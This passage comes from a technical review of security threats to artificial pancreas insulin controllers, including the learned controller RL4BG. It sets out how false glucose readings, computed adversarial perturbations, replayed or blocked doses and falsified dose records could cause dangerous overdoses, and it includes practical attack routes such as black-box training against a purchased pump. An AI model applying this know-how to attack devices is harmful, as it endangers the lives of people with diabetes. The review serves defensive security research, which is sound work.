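The danger continues after genuine readings return. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) divides a patient's possible states into a safe region, a hazardous region and a region in between, where at least one control action can still lead back to safety. After an overdose, an insulin-only pump may have no such action left well before glucose is low.

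Falsely low readings make the controller withhold insulin, so true glucose rises. This usually happens more slowly than the fall caused by falsely high readings, and the pump can make up the missing insulin once the readings are right again, but it is still dangerous if it lasts. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent recall of glucose sensors that read too low because of a manufacturing fault. Some wearers had high glucose for days without knowing it, and the reports included 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could send the same kind of false reading to a controller or wearer.

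### Attacks on RL4BG

*Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Chang, Krish and Rahmati, 2024) is the main security study of a learned insulin controller. It tests RL4BG against two classes of glucose sensor malfunction that could have a natural cause or come from an attacker. The "Denial-of-Service" class simulates a worst-case malfunction, while "Subtle manipulations" simulates a failure that is harder to notice and lasts longer.

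Niu and Lam report in their review that a false maximum reading of 400 mg/dL caused hypoglycaemic failure at rates above 40% within a few hours. Changing readings by about 1 mg/dL in either direction also caused harm, which they describe as disproportionate over time in the review's table and as severe in its text, but they give no figure for it.

The first result presumably belongs to the "Denial-of-Service" class, although this kind of attack is usually called false data injection. A controller can detect a missing reading, but a false reading of 400 arrives on time and looks valid, since RL4BG accepts whole numbers from 40 to 400. A simple check that readings lie within the sensor's range would not reject it.

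#### How much of the 40% comes from the attack

Niu and Lam don't define "hypoglycaemic failure" or give the failure rate without false readings, so the 40% figure needs a baseline. Fox and colleagues' own tests provide a rough one. Without careful selection of the trained network, 44.56% of ten-day runs ended in catastrophic failure. Ten days contain 60 four-hour periods, so if the failures were spread evenly, a badly chosen network would fail in only about 1% of periods. Even with such a network, the false readings would account for nearly all of the 40%.

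Failures may not be spread evenly over the ten days, as assumed above. A network that reliably overdosed in its first few hours would produce the same ten-day rate, and the attack would then add much less. "Failure" might also mean something milder, such as any fall below 70 mg/dL. The median patient under RL4BG spent 0.73% of the time below that level, or about ten minutes a day, so some four-hour periods would count as failures without an attack. A rate above 40% would still look abnormal for a well-selected policy, but these two possibilities make it hard to say how many times the attack multiplied the risk.

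If the true rate was only slightly above 40%, more than half of the runs also got through those hours with the reading at its maximum. That would suggest that the dose history partly restrains the policy, or that a meal happened to offset the extra insulin in some runs.

#### Changes of 1 mg/dL

The result for tiny changes is more surprising, because ordinary sensor errors are much larger. RL4BG receives glucose in whole milligrams per decilitre, so the smallest possible change to a reading is 1 mg/dL. In bench tests by Bird and colleagues, a commercial sensor differed from the programmed glucose by 5.6% to 7.0% on average, or 8 to 10 mg/dL at a glucose of 140 mg/dL. Fox and colleagues also trained and tested their policy on readings with simulated sensor noise, and a policy that couldn't tolerate random errors of 1 mg/dL would have done badly in those tests.

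The harm probably depends on which readings the attacker raises and which they lower. Someone who knows the network's weights can calculate which to change in each direction. This is consistent with Niu and Lam's rating of the required access as high, which they give because the attacker must be able to read or estimate the trained model's weights.

Niu and Lam apply that single rating to both results, but it doesn't suit the first. To hold a reading at 400, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network and only has to alter sensor data in transit, which they rate as medium when they discuss constant offsets. This cruder attack is therefore easier than the table suggests, and it is the one with a measured failure rate. Its disadvantage for the attacker is that a wearer who looks at the screen will see an alarming number and may do a finger-prick test.

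*On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Chang, Krish and Rahmati, 2026) is a book chapter that gives an updated summary of the 2024 study, covering the same controller and the same two classes of malfunction. The 2024 paper concluded that such systems "may be vulnerable" to anomalous inputs. The chapter states that they are vulnerable and calls for training that makes them robust to adversarial inputs. Its firmer wording is not independent confirmation, because the chapter summarises the earlier study.

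#### Attacks that last only a short time

An attacker who has to stay near the wearer may have only a few minutes. *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Krish and Rahmati, 2025), by two of the same researchers, examines short attacks on simulated robots. The attacker could change a policy's observations only during a small number of consecutive steps. Earlier attacks had targeted scattered critical moments, which requires access at any time. The short continuous attacks drastically degraded performance and worked as well as the scattered ones.

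How far this applies to insulin dosing is uncertain. A robot can fall over within moments of a wrong movement, whereas glucose responds slowly. A few wrong readings may cause only one or two wrong doses, though even one wrong dose from RL4BG can be large.

### False readings and a conventional controller

Bird and colleagues ran a similar attack on OpenAPS, an open-source controller that calculates doses from equations its developers wrote. OpenAPS accounts for the insulin still acting from earlier doses, and in these experiments it also received the carbohydrate content of each meal.

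Their test rig combines real hardware with a simulated person, an arrangement called hardware-in-the-loop testing. A version of the UVA/Padova model calculates the virtual patient's glucose once a minute. Two pumps then mix a glucose solution with a salt solution to reproduce that concentration in a small chamber, where a commercial CGM measures it. A smartphone passes the reading to OpenAPS, and the resulting dose goes back to the virtual patient and changes their glucose. A new concentration takes about 2.4 minutes to show up in the sensor's signal.

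The scenario simulated one virtual adult eating a single 60-gram meal and was repeated three times. Without interference, the readings differed from the virtual patient's true glucose by 3.6% on average. In the attack, software on a phone replaced the sensor's readings with higher ones for part of the run, and the average error rose to 18.8%. OpenAPS responded with larger doses than in the normal runs, and active insulin spiked about 100 minutes in.

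The virtual patient's true glucose did not justify that increase. Bird and colleagues warn that the extra insulin could be life-threatening if nobody noticed, but they report no figure for time below 70 mg/dL during the attack. The experiment therefore shows that false readings change the insulin dose a conventional controller gives, but not how often they cause hypoglycaemia.

Two details make the result more worrying than its small size suggests. The attack lapsed intermittently, so the readings jumped between false high values and genuine ones. Sensors of this type normally shut down when their readings change implausibly fast, but this one kept working, and the researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer. The average error also stayed below 20%, the clinical performance limit that Bird and colleagues use to judge the rig. That average doesn't show the direction of the errors,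 and consistently high readings are much more dangerous than scattered errors of the same size, because each one pushes the controller to give more insulin.

### Whether learned controllers are more fragile

The two experiments don't show which controller is more vulnerable, because Chang and colleagues reported a failure rate for RL4BG, Bird and colleagues reported a change in dose for OpenAPS, and the false readings differed in size and duration. Niu and Lam give no failure rate for a conventional controller under the readings that caused RL4BG to fail. The OpenAPS result does show that the problem doesn't come only from machine learning. Any controller that treats a false high reading as accurate may give more insulin in response.

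If a reading is stuck at its maximum, some conventional controllers might do worse than RL4BG. If a plain PID controller has a target of 120 mg/dL and receives a constant false reading of 400, the error stays at 280. The accumulated error therefore grows by the same amount every five minutes, and the dose keeps rising until it reaches some limit. Fox and colleagues point out that PID controllers without safety modifications can cause hypoglycaemia even when the readings are accurate. RL4BG receives its recent doses as a separate input and may have learned to give less insulin after several large ones. An MPC controller would forecast a fall in glucose from the insulin already given, but when the readings don't fall, it may treat the difference as an unannounced meal.

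The maximum permitted dose also matters, and it has little to do with whether the controller is learned. A conventional controller that had to cover unannounced meals would need the same freedom as RL4BG to give large doses. A learned controller that only adjusts basal insulin would be much harder to manipulate into giving a fatal overdose.

The best argument that learned controllers are more fragile than PID controllers is that tiny changes to the readings may cause severe harm. A PID controller changes the dose in proportion to changes in the readings. A constant error of 1 mg/dL moves the wearer's glucose by 1 mg/dL, and errors that alternate up and down cause small, bounded changes in the dose. With a neural network, small errors can have large effects, because the output can change sharply between two nearly identical inputs. If changes of 1 mg/dL do cause severe harm in RL4BG, a plain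 PID controller doesn't share that weakness. But Niu and Lam's account includes no published figure for this result, so the claim of extra fragility rests on the less well-documented half of the evidence.

*GUIDE* (2026), however, describes an earlier dosing framework by Emerson and others, which learned from recorded data instead of live trial and error, as robust to irregular meals and sensor errors. This suggests that the framework can tolerate ordinary faults, but it is little evidence that it can withstand an attacker, who can choose the error that does the most damage.

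Designers can also adjust a learned controller to handle a kind of false reading they know about in advance. Emerson and colleagues simulated "compression lows", the false drops that occur when a sleeping wearer lies on the sensor, and adjusted a learned controller called PAINT to prefer higher doses whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. PAINT then gave significantly more insulin during the false lows. It still reduced the dose somewhat, possibly because the training data contained little variety in dosing just after such events, and so few examples of the better response.

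A controller that has learned to discount rapid falls in glucose would keep giving insulin during a genuine one, when it should stop. An attacker could exploit the same rule by imitating a pattern that the controller has learned to ignore. Training cannot remove the underlying problem that two different situations in the body can produce exactly the same readings.

Designers of protective systems have often assumed that glucose readings are correct. Zhou and colleagues inserted faults into two conventional controllers, one of them OpenAPS, and built a monitor to catch unsafe doses, but they assumed that both the monitor and the controller receive correct sensor data. *GlucOS* (2024), a security design for automated insulin delivery, is meant to keep people safe even if the dosing model is malicious, but it also assumes that the glucose monitor is free of attacks. A separate check on the dose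 helps little if it uses the same false reading as the controller. Low-glucose alarms and the rule in some pumps that suspends insulin at low glucose both have this weakness, since neither will act while the reported value is high.

A fair comparison would test RL4BG, a PID controller and OpenAPS on the same virtual patients, with the same false readings and the same maximum dose. It would also count each controller's failures without an attack, so that failures caused by poor baseline control weren't blamed on the false readings.

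### What simulated patients can show

Nobody could ethically run that comparison on people, so it is better suited to simulation. A simulator records the patient's true glucose at every moment, so researchers can easily measure how far the readings have drifted from it. They can also simulate the same day with and without the attack, so any difference in outcome comes from the false readings. Software alone can't show how a real sensor responds to the interference, but Bird and colleagues' hardware did, including the sensor's failure to shut down.

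Simulators are least reliable after a severe overdose, when accuracy matters most. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026), which sets out tests for new versions of a dosing algorithm, describes this limit. One of its methods replays recorded patient data and assumes that the effect of insulin grows in proportion to the dose. This assumption works for small differences in dosing but fails in severe hypoglycaemia, when the body releases its own stored glucose, so the tests do not cover catastrophic failures. The other method uses simglucose, the open-source version of the UVA/Padova model, which leaves out influences such as illness and hydration.

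RL4BG was trained in that open-source simulator, and Bird and colleagues adapted the same model for their virtual patients. An error in how the model handles large overdoses would therefore affect both sets of results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. Real differences between people add to the uncertainty. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses diabetes to test whether a policy that was safe in training stays safe with virtual patients unlike those it trained on. The paper also recommends testing with noise and rare events, and it warns that researchers may tune controllers to score well in a simulator without making them safer in practice.

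The simulation's largest omission is probably the wearer's own behaviour. An alert person who felt shaky would eat, but RL4BG's simulated patients never eat in response to symptoms. The simulated failure rate may be more accurate for a sleeping wearer, because the low-glucose alarm that should wake them depends on the same false readings.

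## Small input changes computed to mislead glucose neural networks

An attacker can calculate a small change to the inputs that pushes a neural network towards a wrong output, rather than holding a reading at 400 mg/dL. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. The idea became known through image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to see can make a network mislabel a picture. A dosing network has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, which leaves less room for a harmful pattern. However, Chang and colleagues' result for changes of 1 mg/dL suggests that RL4BG may have a similar weakness.

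### Computed changes compared with bias and noise

A simple example formula computes a dose from 48 readings. It gives the 24 newest readings a weight of 0.1 and the 24 oldest a weight of −0.1, so the dose goes up when glucose is rising. The table shows how much the dose changes when every reading changes by 1 mg/dL.

| Change to the readings | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Constant bias: every reading goes up | 0 |
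| Random noise: each reading goes up or down by chance | Typically about 0.7 |
| Computed: the newest 24 go up and the oldest 24 go down | 4.8 |

A constant bias cancels out here, and random noise mostly does too. An attacker who knows the weights can choose whether to raise or lower each of the 48 readings so that the effects add up. Random noise would almost never produce that pattern, because there are about 280 trillion possible combinations. A controller can therefore pass long tests with random sensor noise and still be very sensitive to one particular pattern.

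Close to any given input, a neural network behaves much like such a formula, although it has no fixed weights of this kind between input and output. The slopes of the output with respect to each input make up the gradient, which many attacks follow. These slopes depend on the situation, so a pattern that raises the dose after breakfast might do nothing at midnight. Finding the worst case for a network requires a search, whereas an engineer can read it directly from the weights of the simple formula.

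### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem a general form. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an attacker, ν, to the ordinary version. The attacker replaces the state s that the policy sees with another state ν(s), taken from a permitted set B(s):

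a_t ~ π( · | ν(s_t) ), with ν(s_t) in B(s_t)

s_{t+1} ~ P( · | s_t, a_t )

The policy chooses its action from the altered state, but the next state depends on the true one. The attacker picks the alteration ν to minimize the expected discounted sum of rewards. In an artificial pancreas, the controller responds to the glucose values it receives, while the wearer's body responds to the insulin the pump delivered.

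The set B(s) usually contains states close to the true one, for example those within the sensor's normal error. Without such a limit the problem becomes trivial, because the attacker could feed the policy readings that have no relation to the patient's true state. Holding the glucose reading at 400 mg/dL almost does this.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. The loss in expected reward is at most α · D, where

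α = 2 · [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · R_max

R_max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. D measures how much a permitted alteration can change the policy's choice of action, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap between the old and new choices). With RL4BG's γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times R_max. But RL4BG's rewards are never positive, so its total discounted loss can't exceed 100 times R_max, and the theorem gives a tighter limit only if D is below about 0.005. Fox and colleagues also removed the randomness from the policy at test time. Any change in the dose, however slight, therefore makes D equal to 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for RL4BG.

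The formal model also gives the attacker more freedom than an attacker on the sensor link would have, because it allows new changes to the policy's entire input at every step. On the sensor link, an attacker can change each reading only once, as it arrives, and the false value then moves through 48 positions in RL4BG's input. A false reading that raises the dose when it is newest may lower the dose an hour later. Malware that can rewrite the stored history on a phone is closer to the attacker in the model.

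### When small errors add up

An attack on an image classifier succeeds or fails on a single output, whereas perturbations in reinforcement learning "cascade through trajectories and compound over time" (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*).

A perturbation that raises one of RL4BG's doses by 5% of the maximum for a single step adds about as much insulin as 11 minutes of basal delivery, which the controller can offset by briefly pausing delivery. Twenty such errors in a row, over 100 minutes, add up to a full meal bolus. To offset that, the pump would have to withhold basal insulin for 3.6 hours, and most of the excess would have yet to act.

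In practice the controller would probably respond before then. If the readings stay close to the truth, it can detect falling glucose and cut the dose. Other controllers recover similarly. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked a policy that charges and discharges a building's battery. Their simplest attacks changed its action at nearly every step but had a relatively small effect on electricity use. An attack that aimed for the most harmful action at each step more than tripled consumption but obviously distorted the data.

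The effect of a perturbation also depends on which inputs it changes. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) spread a perturbation evenly over all the inputs of a simulated wheeled robot, and the robot wandered a little but still reached its goal. When they concentrated the same total change on the inputs covering the area ahead of it, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal. Timing may matter as much as size, a point *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits to earlier work by Lin and colleagues. For insulin, the most dangerous time is probably just after a large meal dose, when much of the insulin has yet to act and pausing basal delivery can't offset much additional insulin.

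Neural networks are only one source of this vulnerability. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues solved a small grid puzzle exactly, without a neural network. An attacker who could shift the agent's reported position by one square still made it walk into traps repeatedly. The policy was optimal when the reported position was accurate, but it left no margin for error. A smoother network would not fix this weakness in a dosing policy.

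### A dosing network with 74 inputs

The two most detailed glucose experiments attacked networks trained on recorded patient data, not controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) attacked a network they describe as an artificial-pancreas controller. Its 74 inputs are the last 37 glucose and 37 insulin values, at five-minute intervals, and its output is the next dose. It was trained on 30 days of records. The attacker knows all the network's parameters but can change only its inputs, and tries to raise the dose without exceeding an upper safety limit.

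Many attacks follow the gradient and may miss a better solution. Kashyap and colleagues instead used the fact that each unit in this network either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. That let them translate the whole network into linear equations with on-off choices and give these to an optimisation program. The program finds the smallest change that produces the desired output or establishes that none exists within the limits. They ran it on 201 recorded situations:

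| Inputs changed | Largest change to an input | Required rise in output | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 293 of 14,874 (2.0%) |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2,369 of 542,901 (0.4%) |
| All 74 | 5 | 20 | 201 of 201 |

The low percentages are misleading, because the program tried every input and every pair in each situation, while an attacker needs only one that works. Each situation had an average of about 1.5 vulnerable single inputs and 12 vulnerable pairs, though these may have been concentrated in a few situations. A stricter test used one situation with a correct output of 204 and allowed input changes of up to 5. Changing any single input could not raise the output to 210 or more. Changing two inputs could do so for 13 of the 2,701 pairs, but none reached 215. Changing all 74 inputs raised the output as far as 220.

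The units make it unclear what these numbers mean. Kashyap and colleagues give the insulin dose in mg/dL, with typical values from 100 to 300, and put glucose between 0 and 0.3. Those ranges would fit if the labels were reversed, with glucose in the hundreds and insulin in fractions of a unit. If someone swapped the labels, the network probably predicts glucose rather than a dose, and the "overdose" of 10 is a forecast error of 10 mg/dL, about as large as the average error of the commercial sensor in Bird and colleagues' bench tests. The changes to the insulin values would then not be small, since the attack could move them anywhere in their normal range.

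An attacker could falsify all 74 inputs over about three hours by altering only the newest glucose value and the newest insulin value in each five-minute cycle, because earlier values carry over from one cycle to the next. *ReLUSyn* dismisses an attack on all 74 inputs as impractical because it would mean falsifying 74 values every five minutes, but this method requires only two. The attacker would need access to the dose record as well as the sensor data, and a false value would not be the most effective one for every input position it passed through.

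### Glucose forecasts for real patients

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, attacked a neural network that forecasts glucose. They had in mind a commercial app that recommends insulin doses, but its algorithm is confidential, so they used a published model of the same general kind. The data came from OhioT1DM, a public dataset on people with type 1 diabetes, and covered six patients for eight weeks each, with readings about every five minutes.

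The attacker could change only the CGM readings and didn't know the network's structure or parameters, but could read other data, such as meals and doses, from the wearer's phone. The attacker wanted the network to forecast high glucose when the true level was normal or low, so that the app would recommend too much insulin. Elnawawy and colleagues kept the altered readings physiologically possible, between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 after a meal. An attack succeeded if the forecast was in the high range, above 125 for a fasting patient or above 180 after a meal.

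| True glucose | Patient state | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100.0% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100.0% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100.0% |

Raising a reading from 90 to 180 doubles it, so these perturbations are not small. The altered readings also had to lie above the same threshold that the forecast had to cross, so even a naive method that repeated the latest reading would be fooled every time. The low success rates are therefore more informative than the high ones, because they suggest that some patients' models relied enough on other data to resist a false high value. Ordinary forecast errors averaged about 18 mg/dL, so some forecasts for a fasting patient just below 125 would have crossed the threshold without an attack.

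*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 12 patients and again found differences between them, classing three as less vulnerable. Two of those three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose in their unaltered records. Neither study simulated a pump or the wearer's response to a wrong dose, so the success rates count wrong forecasts and do not directly measure how often hypoglycaemia would follow.

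An experiment in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests a program that is closer to a policy that learns by trial and error. The program learns to choose meal boluses of up to 15 units in the UVA/Padova simulator while the carbohydrate information contains errors. These errors were random, typically about the amount of carbohydrate in two slices of bread, so the experiment tested tolerance of noise rather than of the attacks named in the paper's title.

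### A robot that leaves its track

Robotics research shows more clearly how computed input changes can affect a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a small wheeled robot that uses camera images to steer round an indoor track. Software altered the processed image and speed data before they reached the policy. The attacker worked from recordings of normal driving, without access to the policy's parameters and without querying the policy.

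With the computed changes, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all five runs with random changes within the same limit and in all 20 runs without an attack. These runs measured, on a physical machine, the same difference between noise and computed changes as in the earlier example.

An attack can make a policy much less safe while barely reducing its reward. On a simulated road, the attack raised average speed violations from 0.01 to 11.93 per run, while the reward for driving fell by only about 4%. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in teams of cooperating agents. Insulin controllers offer less scope for this, because RL4BG's reward is itself a measure of glucose risk.

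Two features of RL4BG probably affect its vulnerability, in addition to its large maximum dose. First, it can choose any dose in a continuous range. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that a fixed set of actions cut the effect of an attack by about three-quarters. The cautious controller that Zhu, Li and colleagues designed in 2020 has five basal rates and may benefit in the same way. Second, RL4BG always gives the same dose for the same input, so it lacks the randomness that can limit some attacks. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* that attacks aimed at a single sampled action have limited effect on a policy that chooses partly at random.

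### How much the attacker has to know

*ReLUSyn* assumes complete knowledge of the network, and Kashyap and colleagues concede that the parameters of a safety-critical system are hard to obtain. But an attacker doesn't always need them. If a policy doesn't change, finding the most harmful changes to its inputs is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained an attacking program by trial and error, which required running the policy many times but not seeing its parameters. In one test, the program made a simulated walker go backwards, while earlier attacks had only stopped it. Someone who bought the same model of insulin pump as the victim's might be able to run its controller repeatedly at home to train a similar attack.

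Fan and colleagues' method needed even less knowledge of its target. It forced the robot off the track in five of five runs with full access to the robot's policy, and only slightly less often without access. In simulation, recordings of another safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the policy under attack. Other methods lost more of their effect without full access. One kept the robot in violation or off the track for 84% of the run with full access and 35% without. In the battery experiment, the version without access to the parameters needed larger distortions to do the same harm.

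Public patient records and an open-source simulator provide the equivalent materials for insulin. Whether an attack would transfer from one patient to another is untested. Fan and colleagues did not change the system's physical behaviour between the recordings and the attack, whereas insulin sensitivity differs from person to person, and RL4BG trains a separate policy for each virtual patient. A single policy for all patients, like Milton and Lieck's, would give an attacker a more uniform target.

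Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the optimisation program behind *ReLUSyn* needed well under a second for each attempt and a controller doses only every five minutes. Access is harder, since the attacker has to read and replace data on the sensor link or the phone, cycle after cycle. *GlucOS* describes an attack that avoids this. Someone could serve the wearer food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, for instance in a restaurant, so that an untampered sensor correctly reports glucose values that mislead the model. But a cook has far less control over the readings than someone who can edit them, and would have to know a lot about the wearer.

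### Whether a cruder attack would do

An attacker who can rewrite glucose readings has little need to compute small changes, since a constant offset or a reading fixed at 400 mg/dL can also do harm. Security researchers have made the same objection about network intrusion detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Apruzzese and colleagues as saying that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". A later paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), says there is still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradient-based attacks and considers simple blind changes more practical. That lack of evidence is informative for computer networks, which face real intruders every day, but less so for insulin pumps, which have no known attackers of any kind.

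*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that defenders can handle most of the risk with ordinary measures outside machine learning. This seems right for the sensor link, where message authentication stops a computed change of 1 mg/dL as surely as a jump to 400 mg/dL. Malware on the phone could bypass authentication, but it could also change the dose directly, so it would have little need to mislead the network.

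Small changes also leave the wearer's other protections working. If every false reading stays within 5 mg/dL of the truth, an alarm set at 70 mg/dL will sound by the time true glucose falls below 65. A rule that suspends insulin at low glucose will also work almost normally, whereas a reading stuck at 400 mg/dL disables both protections. To cause severe harm, a small perturbation would have to trigger a large overdose while glucose still looked normal, which is possible only if changing a reading by a few mg/dL can greatly change the dose.

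The strongest reason to take computed changes seriously is that they are harder to notice. A finger-prick test would agree with the false reading to within the test's own error, and software that rejects sudden jumps might accept it. Computed changes would therefore be most useful to an attacker facing a system that already blocks crude ones. The glucose experiments have not tested attacks designed to evade a detector. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) still assume an attacker who doesn't know that a detector is there.

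## Altered insulin commands and false delivery records

An attacker can also change the insulin dose without altering the glucose readings. The false dose comes from outside the control algorithm, so whether that algorithm is a PID formula or a neural network matters only afterwards, when the controller has to correct for the dose's effects.

### What the controller can still correct

When the glucose readings are true, the controller cuts later doses once an overdose starts to lower glucose. The low-glucose alarm sounds when it should, and a finger-prick test matches the displayed reading. An alert wearer therefore has a much better chance of catching the overdose than with false high readings, which keep the alarm from sounding.

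The correction comes late, though, because the whole extra dose is under the skin by the time the readings show a clear fall. The pump can then only withhold insulin. To balance two extra doses at RL4BG's maximum, it would have to withhold basal insulin for 7.2 hours, which is longer than the six hours the doses act. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher named Radcliffe suspended his own pump from outside and found that he could also make it deliver more insulin. If an attacker also blocked the controller's order to stop, the pump wouldn't withhold insulin.

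An insulin dose of the right size can still do harm if it is delivered at the wrong time. *Propositional Inference for IoT Based Dosage Calibration System Using Private Patient-Specific Prescription* (Gopalakrishnan, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) lists disrupted timing as a danger alongside raised and lowered doses. If a meal bolus arrives an hour late, glucose climbs first, and much of the insulin then acts after the body has absorbed the food.

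### Replayed and blocked doses

Walenda and colleagues simulated replay attacks and attacks that block insulin delivery in *SecAP* (2023), using Glucosym, a simulator with ten patient profiles. According to Niu and Lam, replay had the greatest effect when the repeated doses were large. Blocking delivery was most effective when doses were low and rising. It kept glucose out of range for longer than replay did and caused larger spikes and dips.

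That is a little surprising, because missing insulin usually does harm more slowly than extra insulin. Timing may explain it. A controller orders low, rising doses when glucose has just begun to climb, so a block then removes insulin as the need for it grows. The dips could come later, if the controller responds to high glucose with large doses once delivery resumes. An hour at 200 mg/dL also adds as much to time out of range as an hour at 50, so the result doesn't show that blocking is the more dangerous attack. Niu and Lam give no glucose values for either attack.

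Walenda and colleagues looked for consecutive identical doses as a sign of replay and a run of zeros as a sign of blocking. Both patterns also occur in normal use, because a steady basal rate produces identical doses and a controller outputs zeros whenever it suspends insulin. RL4BG would cause many false alarms, since half of its output range means no insulin. If an attacker replayed a single bolus hours later, the replay check would miss it because there would be no run of repeated values.

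Ordinary pump faults better show how long blocked delivery can go unnoticed. A blocked tube, or a failure at the infusion site, where the tube enters the skin, stops insulin much as a jammed command does. Niu and Lam's review covers several methods for detecting these faults. Facchinetti and colleagues (2013) detected 75% of pump failures, after an hour on average. Howsmon and colleagues (2018) detected 22 of 25 infusion-site failures in a two-week study of 19 people, with a false alarm every four or five days. Del Favero and colleagues (2014) detected 90% of bolus faults in simulated patients but only half of the basal failures. Small missing doses change glucose gradually, so an attack that blocked only basal insulin would be harder to detect.

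Other rules depend on the context of the dose. Prematilake and colleagues (2021) built a controller board that checks for repeated boluses and for boluses that don't match a meal. The second rule suits hybrid systems, in which users announce meals, but RL4BG receives no meal announcements, so every dose it gave for food would break the rule.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement, in which the pump checks each new prescription against a tamper-evident record and halts if the check fails. They argue that this leaves an attacker nothing to exploit between correct delivery and a halt. But halting also blocks insulin, and someone who can't forge a prescription might still be able to stop the pump by corrupting one. The scheme also requires a doctor to enter each prescription and a chief doctor, a nurse and a caretaker to approve it. That may work for settings that change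 every few weeks, but not for a new dose every five minutes.

### When the record and the insulin disagree

A controller calculates the active insulin from a record of past doses. That record may contain the doses the controller ordered or the doses the pump confirmed, and either can differ from the doses that reached the body.

A very simple controller shows what goes wrong. If S is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes, the controller computes

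new dose = (glucose − target) / S − recorded active insulin

Once all the insulin has acted, glucose will have fallen by S for every unit that was really there. Combining the two gives

final glucose = target − S × (true active insulin − recorded active insulin)

This holds as long as the new dose isn't negative. The formula no longer includes the current reading, so a perfect sensor doesn't remove the error.

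Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The last dose, given two hours ago, was 3 units. If insulin acted evenly over six hours, a third of that dose would have been used up and 2 units would still be active.

| What happened to the 3-unit dose | Active insulin on record | True active insulin | New dose | Final glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
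| Delivered and recorded | 2 units | 2 units | 0 units | 120 mg/dL |
| Delivered but missing from the record | 0 units | 2 units | 2 units | 40 mg/dL |
| Recorded but never delivered | 2 units | 0 units | 0 units | 200 mg/dL |

An attacker could produce the second row by sending a bolus directly to the pump, if the controller records only its own orders. The third row could result from a blocked command that the controller logs as delivered.

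Real insulin doesn't act evenly, and a closed loop repeats the calculation every five minutes. In the second row, later readings would show glucose falling and the controller would stop giving insulin, but the 2 unnecessary units would already be under the skin. With a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump would need to pause for two hours to make up for them. The third row is less urgent because glucose stays high only until the controller stops counting the undelivered dose as active and corrects the high glucose.

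RL4BG has no explicit formula for active insulin, so any estimate is implicit in the network's weights. During training, the insulin delivery record presumably matched what the simulated pump delivered, so training would not have taught the policy to discount false records.

The policy's response is hard to predict. If the pump delivers extra insulin that isn't recorded, glucose falls without a visible cause, but the policy may still cut the dose in response to the fall. Insulin that is recorded but never delivered is a harder case, because the policy may mistake the lack of response for a large meal and keep dosing, as with false high readings. It would then be ordering large doses when delivery resumes.

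Recording the dose the pump confirms, rather than the dose the controller ordered, would prevent some of these errors. It wouldn't help with a leak at the infusion site, because the pump would correctly report pushing the insulin out even though the insulin never reached the body. It also wouldn't help if an attacker had altered the pump driver (the software that operates the pump), which is a threat *GlucOS* was designed to address.

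### Doses chosen to harm one patient

*Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection using interval-based temporal patterns* (Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who stays within the pump's dose limits but chooses doses that are wrong for a particular patient. The attacker first predicts how that patient's glucose will respond to a given dose, with a reported accuracy of nearly 90%.

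The researchers used 225,780 log entries collected over four years from the pumps and sensors of 47 people with type 1 diabetes, 13 adults and 34 children. All were patients at two clinics of a medical centre in Beer-Sheva, Israel. Since the researchers could not test overdoses on patients, they used their glucose predictor to create simulated records of attacks, including the body's response. They then searched the logs for patterns in how insulin and glucose changed together over time, and trained several kinds of classifier on them, from logistic regression to neural networks.

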